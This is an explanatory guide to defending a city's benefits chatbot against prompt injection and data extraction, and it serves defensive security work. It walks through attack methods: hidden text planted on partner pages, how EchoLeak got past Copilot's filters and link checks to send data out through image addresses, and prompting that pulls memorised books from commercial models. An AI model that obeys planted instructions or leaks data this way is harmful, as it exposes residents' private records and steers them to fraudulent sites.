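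Chat applications use markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but these markers are tokens too. They affect the model's behavior because the provider trained it on many examples in which text after one marker took precedence over text after another. Other features of the text can outweigh that training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds language models, cites research in which models inferred who was speaking from the form of a text, regardless of its real source. If a paragraph on a partner's page reads like a developer's instruction, the model may follow it as one.

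Prompt injection can happen unintentionally. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for human readers. For example, an editor at the advice centre might add the line "disregard the income limits given elsewhere, they are out of date", and the assistant could then ignore the correct limit it had found on the city's page.

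### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Software uses the language SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose an older web form on the city's site built its command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed as a case number. A visitor could type a quotation mark followed by more SQL. The database would treat the quotation mark as the end of the case number and run the rest as a command, perhaps listing every case in the table.

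Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query:

`SELECT status FROM cases WHERE case_number = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command without the visitor's entry. It then takes the entry as the value for the question mark and compares it with the stored case numbers. If the entry is full of SQL, it matches no case, and the database does not run it.

When an application inserts a web page into a prompt template, it joins the two into one sequence before the model runs, and no later step prevents the page from altering the structure. The template therefore lacks the protection of a parameterised SQL query, which it resembles. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who rely on it will expect a complete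 fix. He thinks there is a good chance that none will ever exist.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The assistant can read case files, so a stranger who controls its requests can use that access. In ordinary software, programmers can fix a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because this check would have to happen inside a system that does not separate one party's words from another's. Operators can make attacks rarer and less harmful, but he suggests that a language model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

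OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the argument from architecture establishes only that the model offers no guarantee, not how often attacks work, and for some models the success rate is now low.

### How a partner page reaches another resident

Suppose someone gets the password of a volunteer at the tenants' advice centre and adds a sentence to the centre's page on appeals, in white letters on a white background. Overnight, the city's indexing software copies the page. The software ignores colour, so the hidden sentence becomes ordinary text in the index.

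The next morning a resident asks how to appeal against a rejected housing allowance. The software retrieves the altered passage, including the sentence written for AI assistants, with its false claim that all appeals go through a certain web address. The model writes four correct sentences about appeals and adds the address. The chat page turns the address into a link, and the resident follows it to a fraudulent site and enters her bank details.

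A filter on the chat box would have found nothing, since her message was entirely ordinary and the attacker never used the assistant. For harm to occur, the software had to retrieve the passage, the model had to follow it and the chat page had to display the result:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(displayed, if followed)

If 2% of the 100,000 monthly messages retrieve the passage, the model follows it in 1% of those cases, and the chat page displays every link, the attack reaches 20 residents a month. With a model that follows the passage 0.2% of the time, the number falls to 4. If the page displays only addresses on an approved list, the number is zero for this attack, however the model behaves.

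The average is a crude guide here because all 2,000 answers draw on the same planted sentence, which may work on most readings or on none. The attacker also gets 2,000 tries without sending a message, so a limit on messages per visitor doesn't slow the attack.

### Training the model to rank instructions

One way to lower the middle factor is to train the model to give some sources precedence over others. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests this ability, which it distinguishes from ordinary instruction following because the model must decide which instruction prevails when two sources conflict. System and developer messages rank highest, then the user's requests, then retrieved pages and other tool results.

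Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2024. They generated artificial conflicts between sources ranked on three levels and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranked source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels. It also applies the "no write up" rule from older computer security, under which a tool result must never override the platform's safety policy. The model learns this rule from examples and may still break it, whereas in a database or an operating system, software enforces such a rule.

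OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results released with the model in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Against malicious instructions in outside content, the success rate rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 queries to about 1 in 480. These figures come from evaluations with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra, so attackers with other methods may well do better.

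*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the ranking brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request. Those results predate Astra and are weak evidence about it. The ranking rule itself, at least as that paper states it, has a more lasting weakness. Models should follow lower-ranking text unless it conflicts with a higher instruction, but if the city's system prompt doesn't mention web addresses, a planted sentence that supplies one doesn't conflict with it. The city should therefore put explicit rules about addresses in the prompt, for example that appeals go only through the city's own site.

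Only the provider can retrain a rented model, so the city can use this defence only by choosing a model that resists attacks well. A city that runs its own model can go further by taking a model not trained to follow instructions and training it for a single task. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested this approach, known as JATMO, on summaries of product reviews. They attacked each model with 72 prompts for each of two goals. The attacks succeeded about 10%, 11% and 25% of the time against the three single-task models, and 100% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an ordinary instruction-following model.

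The gain came with much worse summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with reference summaries, JATMO's single-task models scored 0.29 to 0.43 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.88. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-3.5 had also written the references and is far larger. Attacks in other languages and attacks that mentioned programming still got through. Residents write to a city in many languages and ask for more than one kind of task, so JATMO suits a narrow component better than the whole assistant.

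### Marking untrusted text

The city can apply spotlighting without training a model. The city would change the untrusted text so that its origin stays visible throughout, and explain the change in the system prompt. Hines and colleagues, who developed the method at Microsoft, tested it on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to ignore the task and return one keyword. The table gives their results for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

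| Method | What the software does | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Tells the model to ignore instructions in the document | Close to the 60% without any defence | Not reported |
| Delimiting | Also puts special symbols before and after the document | About half as many | Not reported |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space in the document with a special character | 3.1% for summaries, 8.0% for questions | No loss on four language benchmarks |
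| Encoding | Converts the document into a code such as base64 | 0.0% for summaries, 1.8% for questions | Severe losses; almost none for GPT-4 |

An attacker who learns which delimiters the city uses can write them into his own text to make the document appear to have ended. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest a character from a reserved range that does not normally occur in text. The software can remove that character from the page before marking it. Encoding requires a capable model, and base64 makes a text a third longer in characters, which raises the bill when the city pays by the token.

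These percentages come from old models and a very simple attack, so they show that marking can help but don't predict the rate for a current service. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, casts some doubt on whether marking works as intended. The method it describes inserted a warning token every eight characters, and experiments indicated that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the malicious instruction. If so, the model learns less about where the text came from than the designers intended. The protection will probably also be weaker in some languages, so a city whose residents speak forty languages should test it in more than one.

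Two related methods are less useful for partner pages. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) finds that "sandwich prompting", which repeats the system prompt after the user's message, improves robustness modestly but does nothing against indirect injection. StruQ structures the prompt with special tokens, which a model may ignore if it hasn't been trained to recognize them.

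Marking also does not protect against false statements, such as a wrong income limit on the advice centre's page, because they contain no instruction for the model to ignore.

### Filters that look for attacks

A detection filter estimates whether a text contains an injection before the main model acts on it. The simplest filters search for known phrases. David C advises caution with these, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters based on small models recognise meaning as well as wording, but an attacker can also adjust the text to evade them.

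Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences on ten open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The defences included input filters, comparison with known attacks and a vote among several answers. They stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts that embedded the attacker's goal in a story or a chain of reasoning consistently got past them. Most services rent far larger models, so the finding matters mainly to operators who run a small model on their own machines.

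Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses filters it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In its coding tests for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, probes cut the share of injection attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%. For Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. A filter that works well on one model evidently may not work as well on another.

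The filter's main drawback is false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages, it blocks about 1,000 of them a month. Suppose the assistant also receives 500 attacks a month and the filter catches 90% of them. It then blocks 450 attacks, so more than two in three blocked messages are genuine ones from residents. False alarms are a much smaller problem when the same filter screens the partner pages. If the index has 20,000 passages, a 1% error rate means someone has to check 200 passages once, and after that only changed passages need checking. The city can therefore use a far stricter setting there without refusing any resident's message.

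The value of a filter against prompt injection depends on what an attacker can do after getting past it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That is right if a single success opens the case database, but 99% is rather good if the attacker can only make the model write something rude.

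### What developers measured in 2026

In 2026 the large developers published injection results for their models in enough detail to help a buyer. The most comparable test comes from Gray Swan, a security-testing company that ran public competitions and selected successful attacks from them. The table lists results for two models. Claude Opus 5 was tested in the mode where it reasons before it acts.

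| Model | Attack | Tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 selected Gray Swan attacks, no added safeguards | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Planted text in coding tasks, automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of tries, 13 scenarios; with probes 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Planted text while the model operates a computer, automated attacker | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of tries, 1 scenario; with probes 0.25%, 1 scenario |
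| Claude Opus 5 | Planted text in web pages, attacks by professional testers | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of tries, 11 scenarios; with all safeguards none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

The 2.0% and the 8.5% cannot be used to rank the two models, because they come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both publications. Its attack success rate within 15 tries is 20.0% in Anthropic's and about a third higher, 27.0%, in OpenAI's, which uses the larger set.

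Averages can also hide weak spots. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 tries (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. About 1 try in 13 worked there, and none worked in the other 13 scenarios. Successes in the coding test were also unevenly spread. If every try had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, about 27 of the 40 scenarios should have failed at least once within 200 tries, but only 13 did. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, and a buyer cannot tell from a system card which kind her own service resembles.

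The coding test has the same format as item 6(b) of the clause, 40 series of up to 200 attempts. A service with these results, 13 failed series without probes or 4 with them, would exceed the limit of 2. The tests are not equivalent, because Anthropic's attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models and an attacker can do much less with the city's assistant. But a supplier who relies only on renting a strong model to meet the limit is taking a considerable risk.

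Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts without safeguards, and a 57.1% chance with them. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The assistant's partner pages are outside content of this kind.

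Cheaper variants of a model can also be more vulnerable. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Anthropic measured attack success rates within 15 tries of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. An operator who switches to a cheaper variant to save on tokens may therefore more than double the success rate. A more capable model is not always safer, however. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of tries against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5.

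The zero result in the browser test, which led The Decoder to ask whether the problem was solved for browsers, applies to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards switched on. These safeguards combine the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. A city that rents only the model should use the 3.70% figure as its starting point.

### Giving the model fewer rights

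Attacks can still succeed against any of these defences, so the next step is to limit what a successful attack can do. To estimate the possible damage, David C proposes assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

This exercise takes about five minutes for the benefits assistant. If the case lookup accepts a case number or a name, the attacker can read any file. If the server takes the identity from the login session, as the clause requires, he can read only his own file, which he could do anyway. Tool parameters are often best set outside the model. The page search is harmless as long as its index holds only public pages, but it would become a risk if someone later added internal guidance for caseworkers.

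David C also reports a rule that Willison worked out in a discussion with Baibhav Bista, that a model's rights should drop to those of any party whose text it reads. The advice centre has no right to see case files, so once the context includes one of its passages, the model should have no access to the case lookup and the context should not contain a case status. Otherwise a planted sentence could get the model to put a user's case details into a link, a leak that falls under data extraction.

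The restriction has to last as long as the retrieved passages, or any answers based on them, remain in the conversation history. Both usually stay there, so a sentence retrieved in the second message can influence a tool call in the fifth. The application must either remove both or keep the lookup off for the rest of the conversation. The drawback is that a resident who asks what is missing from her file and what the advice centre recommends can no longer get both answers from a single model in a single reply.

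### Asking a person first

The application can require a person's approval before it carries out an action with serious consequences. The assistant currently takes no such actions. If the city later lets it change bank details, requiring approval would be worth the extra effort, provided the server displays the old and new account numbers on a separate page. A confirmation written by the model would be useless, because an attacker who controls the model also controls what the confirmation says.

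OpenAI tested a milder version, giving the model written rules on when it must pause and ask. The tests used simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The rules cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra, which did better to begin with. The model still decided when to ask. A server that refuses every change of bank details until someone has clicked on the separate page would not depend on that decision.

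Human approval is also an imperfect control. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Willison describes users who get so many approval requests that they say yes to everything. The city should therefore ask residents for approval rarely, and only about things they can judge, such as whether an account number is their own.

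### Treating the answer as untrusted

If an attacker can influence the model's output, the software that receives it should treat it as untrusted input. The fix for SQL injection works here because the database can keep data and instructions apart, even though the model cannot. If the model writes a search term and the server passes it on through a parameterised query, the database will never execute the term as a command. This protection is lost if the model writes the SQL command itself.

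The chat page also needs protection from the model's output. A browser recognises code in a web page by characters such as the angle bracket. Output encoding replaces these characters with harmless equivalents, so the browser displays the output as text and does not execute it. The page should also not load images from addresses that the model writes, because the image request can send data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

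The clause already limits links to approved sites. Making other web addresses unclickable is not quite enough, since a resident can copy one into her browser, and a fraudster can use a telephone number instead. Ordinary software can find web addresses, telephone numbers and bank account numbers in the answer and remove any that aren't on the city's list. It will occasionally remove something useful, such as the number of a new counselling service, until someone adds it to the list. Encoding and lists don't stop false statements in plain words, such as a wrong deadline ("You have until 31 March").

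### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these restrictions. It treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components" inside a secure framework, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025).

It builds on an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model uses tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by label, without seeing their contents. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads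 the notes and returns an address. If an attacker has altered the notes, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without having seen any of the altered text.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Suppose a logged-in resident asks for her case status and for advice on what counts as a rental contract. A CaMeL-style assistant would work as follows:

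1. The privileged model sees only her request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. Where the program needs something from a web page, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. That model returns a value of a fixed type, such as a date or an email address, or a piece of text.
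4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value that record its sources and who may read it. A value computed from a partner page inherits the page's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the security rules and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
status = get_case_status()
pages  = search_pages("rental contract housing allowance")
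advice = read_in_isolation("What counts as a rental contract?", pages)
show_to_resident(status, advice)
```

If an attacker plants a sentence on a partner page, it enters the program at the third line. The program has already been written by then, so the sentence cannot add a second lookup or a message to somebody else. The tag on `status` allows only this resident to read it, so the interpreter would block any call that sent it elsewhere. If the tools, the interpreter and the rules are correct, these limits hold however cleverly the attacker writes. Willison, who has criticised many proposed defences, called this design the first he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

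The guarantee does not cover what `advice` contains. The quarantined model can still follow the planted sentence and return a false explanation, which the program then displays as planned. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, because the plan is based on it. That assumption fits a personal assistant whose owner has no reason to attack it. On a public service, the user may be the attacker, so the city still has to use the permissions of the user's login to limit what a plan may do.

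Someone also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date, and every rule that requires the user to answer a question adds to the fatigue already described. Some tasks become impossible, mainly those in which the next step depends on what the assistant reads. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that the defended system completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for assistants with tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The defended system therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. Microsoft's comparable design, FIDES, also controls the flow of information with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

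CaMeL seems worth using for an assistant that sends emails and moves documents, even though it means losing one task in twelve. The benefits assistant gains less from it, because the worst an outsider can currently do through a partner page is show a resident false text, which CaMeL does not prevent.

### Choosing a design for the benefits assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including some of CaMeL's developers, collected six simpler design patterns. In all of them, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They think a general-purpose assistant built on current models is unlikely to give reliable guarantees, so each pattern makes the system less flexible.

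| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a narrow result, such as yes or no | Falsify the result for his own document |
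| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text; a model with tools handles it only by label | Falsify what the isolated model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models, as in CaMeL | Falsify content within the program's limits |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes the final answer | Influence which action the model chooses |

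One of their ten case studies, a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions and handles returns, is close to the city's situation. They recommend an action-selector with a list of permitted requests, and context-minimisation where a model has to phrase the result. They also consider a filter that admits only questions about furniture, but note that an attacker can get round it by combining a question about sofas with one about something else.

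The city can't simply copy this design, because its chatbot also reads partner pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk from planted text as low on the assumption that the shop's chatbot reads only the shop's own documents. Combining the action-selector with the isolated reader from the dual LLM pattern would suit the city better.

In this design, a first model call receives only the resident's messages and chooses one of three actions: show the case status, explain something, or refer her to the office. If it chooses the status, the server looks up her case from the login session and displays the result, which no model reads, in a separate box with fixed wording. If it chooses an explanation, a second model call receives her question and the retrieved passages. This second call has no tools and no case data, and the server removes unapproved addresses and numbers from its answer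 before she sees it. The server must also keep this answer out of the conversation history sent to the first call, because the answer could contain a planted sentence.

The resident loses some convenience. The old assistant could tell her in one friendly paragraph that her rental contract was missing and where to upload it. Now she gets a box that reads "rental contract missing" and has to ask what to do. The city can make this easier by adding a button under the box that sends a prewritten question, such as "Which documents count as a rental contract?". The second call then receives the question without her name, her case number or anything else from the file, although the question still suggests what is missing. If the city considers that too sensitive, it can link the button to a fixed page instead.

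An attacker with an account can now see only his own status and perhaps get the second call to produce something off-topic, such as a poem. Someone who alters a partner page can still mislead residents by putting ordinary false statements on it. To make that harder, the city could require that any amount or date in an answer also appear in a retrieved passage from its own site, and refer the resident to the office if it doesn't. This would reduce errors but not eliminate them, because a matching number may belong to a different benefit.

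The design also makes attacks easier to notice. David C recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. When the server removes an unapproved web address from an answer, it can record which passages the model had read. From one such entry, an employee can find the altered page, remove it from the index and call the advice centre.

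## Data extraction: four kinds of data and how each is protected

In the redesigned assistant, no model receives a resident's case status, so no prompt can make a model reveal it. The city can't withhold all data from its models this way. Visitors may try to obtain four kinds of data: the hidden context, documents and case records that the service can fetch, text that the model memorised during training, and the model itself. The people harmed and the protections differ for each kind.

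### Hidden context

Suppose the supplier's developers put the password for the page-search service into the system prompt, along with a note that caseworkers check bank statements only when the rent exceeds €900. Neither belongs there. A visitor who gets the model to repeat its prompt can use the password, and a dishonest applicant can claim a rent of €890 to avoid the check.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the previous edition of the list, tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out most of the rules without its exact wording by sending messages and watching what the assistant refuses. The 2026 edition applies the same advice to all hidden context. According to SC Media, developers should assume people could discover it, and should keep passwords and access tokens out of it.

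The city can follow this advice fairly easily. The password goes into the server's configuration, and the server adds it to each call to the search service, so the model never receives it. The €900 rule belongs in the caseworkers' own software, since the assistant doesn't need it to explain which documents to send. Some rules have to stay in the prompt, such as which questions the assistant should refer to the office. The city should write those on the assumption that they will become public. A filter that compares answers with the prompt will stop word-for-word leaks, but it is likely to miss a translation or a paraphrase.

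OWASP considers a leaked system prompt a smaller problem than relying on the prompt for security. In one of its examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If only the prompt enforces that limit, an attacker can exceed it by misleading the model, without reading the prompt. Enforcing the limit on the bank's server prevents this, even if the attacker knows the figure.

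### The case lookup, built two ways

A leak of case records may harm a resident who has never used the assistant. Whether a stranger can reach that resident's file depends on where the service checks the stranger's access rights.

In the weaker version, the model has a tool called `get_case_status(case_number)`, and the system prompt tells it to reveal a case only to the person it concerns. A man logs in with his own account and asks about case 48213, a number he has seen on a letter to his neighbour. The model calls the tool and the server returns the neighbour's record, so her income and the fact that her rental contract is missing are in the context before the model either reveals or withholds them.

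The model will usually refuse, but he can claim to be her carer, switch languages or ask a question whose answer reveals part of the record. Even a refusal such as "I can't discuss Ms Novak's housing allowance" reveals that she has applied for one. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has about a 2% chance of reading her file.

The clause requires the stronger version, in which the tool, `get_case_status()`, takes no arguments and the server retrieves only the case that belongs to the man's login session. His neighbour's record never enters the context, so no prompt can extract it. The database can also restrict the assistant's connection to the logged-in resident's rows, in case a programmer makes a mistake on the server.

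The remaining problems are those of any website with a login, such as stolen passwords, shared family computers and a cache that shows one resident's page to another. The city also has to provide for people who legitimately act for others. If a daughter handles her father's application, the server must hold a record that he authorised her, and the model should not rely on her claim alone.

### Shared indexes

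Documents need the same kind of check before retrieval. Suppose the supplier serves thirty cities and keeps all their passages, including internal guidance for caseworkers, in one index. Retrieval selects passages by meaning, regardless of who may read them, so without this check a resident of one city could receive a passage from another city's internal guidance.

Some applications fetch the ten closest passages from all thirty cities, then drop those the user has no right to see. This withholds the text but can still reveal that it exists. If most questions return ten passages and a question about closing the benefits office on Mill Road returns two, the user can guess that the eight hidden passages deal with something similar. SC Media notes that authentication alone does not prevent this kind of inference.

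It is safer to select the permitted passages first and search only those. A separate index for each city is safer still, because a faulty filter then can't expose another city's passages, but the supplier must maintain thirty indexes. The embeddings in an index, which are numbers representing the text, also need protection. Researchers have reconstructed short texts from embeddings, so the city should treat a stolen index as a stolen copy of the documents.

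Access rights can also go out of date. If the city withdraws a document on Tuesday and the software next updates the index on Sunday, the assistant may quote it for another five days. For the benefits assistant, the simplest solution is to index only pages that anyone can already read on the web, so that a visitor who extracts the entire index gets only public material.

### Getting the data sent out

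An attacker without a login may still be able to make the assistant send him someone else's data. He needs a model that can read private data, a way to put his own text into its input, and a channel that can carry its output to him. Willison calls this combination a trifecta and thinks the only solution is to remove one of the three.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found the combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). As Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker sends an employee an email that contains hidden instructions. When she later asks Copilot about something else, it retrieves the email along with her files. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When her device tries to load the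 image, it sends the details to the attacker without her clicking anything.

Microsoft had several safeguards. A filter looked for injections, other software removed outside links from answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved domains. The researchers worded the email so that the filter missed it, wrote the link in a form that the software didn't recognise, and found a Microsoft service on an approved domain that would fetch outside addresses on request.

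Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before anyone published the flaw, and said it knew of no attacks on customers that used it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but that word seems too strong for a demonstration by researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that could also send out data from a user's inbox, but only if the user clicked a link.

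The city also has an approved list. If a partner site on it forwards visitors to any address named in a link, an attacker could use that site as the researchers used Microsoft's service. The city should therefore approve complete page addresses, and its server should remove anything the model appends to them. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links, but if the city did the same, residents would have to search for every form themselves.

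Rules for the chat page also don't stop requests sent from a server. ChatGPT's Deep Research could read a user's Gmail and browse the web, and until August 2025 a doctored email could make it visit a web address that contained data from the inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service itself, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring might not have shown it.

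The success rate of this attack varies widely between models. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had a web tool and a fictional company's knowledge base. The agent read a doctored page that told it to send out a secret. The study tried each version of the instruction once, with no defence beyond the model's own training. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of cases with Grok 4, 28.3% with the largest Qwen3 model tested, 10.1% with Llama 4 Maverick and 6.0% with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. A low rate may partly mean that a model couldn't carry out the steps. All four models are now old, but operators should not rely on a model's training alone to protect a secret.

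OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that blocks the channels through which data could be sent out. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. Ordinary software turns off live web access, images in answers, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services, so a misled model cannot turn them back on. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A stored page can still contain a planted instruction that distorts an answer, but the attacker does not receive the user's data.

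Administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, for users in Lockdown Mode. Each exception may reopen a channel for extracting data, and permission to send email would be enough to do so. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode, but Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

He also thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest of the three to cut. In the benefits assistant, it was easier to remove the private data, since the model that reads partner pages has no access to case files. But residents also type private things into the chat ("I left my husband because he hit me, can I still claim for the old flat?"). The model that reads partner pages also reads these messages, so the city still needs to remove unapproved addresses from answers.

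### Text memorised in training

A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word. This may harm a person whose telephone number once appeared on a web page, or a novelist whose book people can now get free. The operator did not train the model but may have to explain why its assistant outputs such text.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training text as extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. ChatGPT, then based on gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed to have memorised almost nothing until the researchers found a type of prompt that made it stop responding as a chatbot and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. They compared this output with nine terabytes of public web text and recovered more than ten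 thousand training examples for $200.

In this state, ChatGPT produced memorised text 150 times as often as in normal operation. The attack worked only on that model, and OpenAI had 90 days to respond before publication. The more lasting finding is that chat training taught the model not to recite its training data but did not remove the data.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for the exact continuation. Two models complied at once. For the other two, the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied. If the continuation was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They counted only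 nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

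GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter, though a refusal doesn't prove that the rest is missing from the model. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and no model could continue it.

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the four. They also mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and for most of the copyrighted books they recovered 10% or less. Models memorise text more readily when it occurs many times in the training data, as a bestseller does. A private person's address that appears on only one page is probably much safer, though nobody can guarantee it. All four models have successors, so the percentages don't describe the models a city would rent today.

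An operator can also weaken the provider's safeguards by accident when fine-tuning a model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no stretch longer than 26 words from any of 81 test books. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced text from books by more than thirty other authors, sometimes in stretches of more than 460 words. Training on artificial stories had little effect, which suggests that training on real prose restored access to text the models already contained.

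Their headline figure, up to 85–90% of a book, needs some care because it combines 100 attempts per excerpt and counts matches as short as five words. In the tests on other authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in stretches of five to nine words. The long stretches are much better evidence of memorisation. A visitor to the city's chat can't fine-tune the model, but the supplier might fine-tune it to improve the assistant's official prose, and should then test for recitation again.

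Only the provider can remove personal data and duplicates before training, but the city has full control over its own data. A model cannot memorise case files it was never trained on, so the contracts should forbid both the supplier and the provider from training on residents' files and conversations.

### Differential privacy

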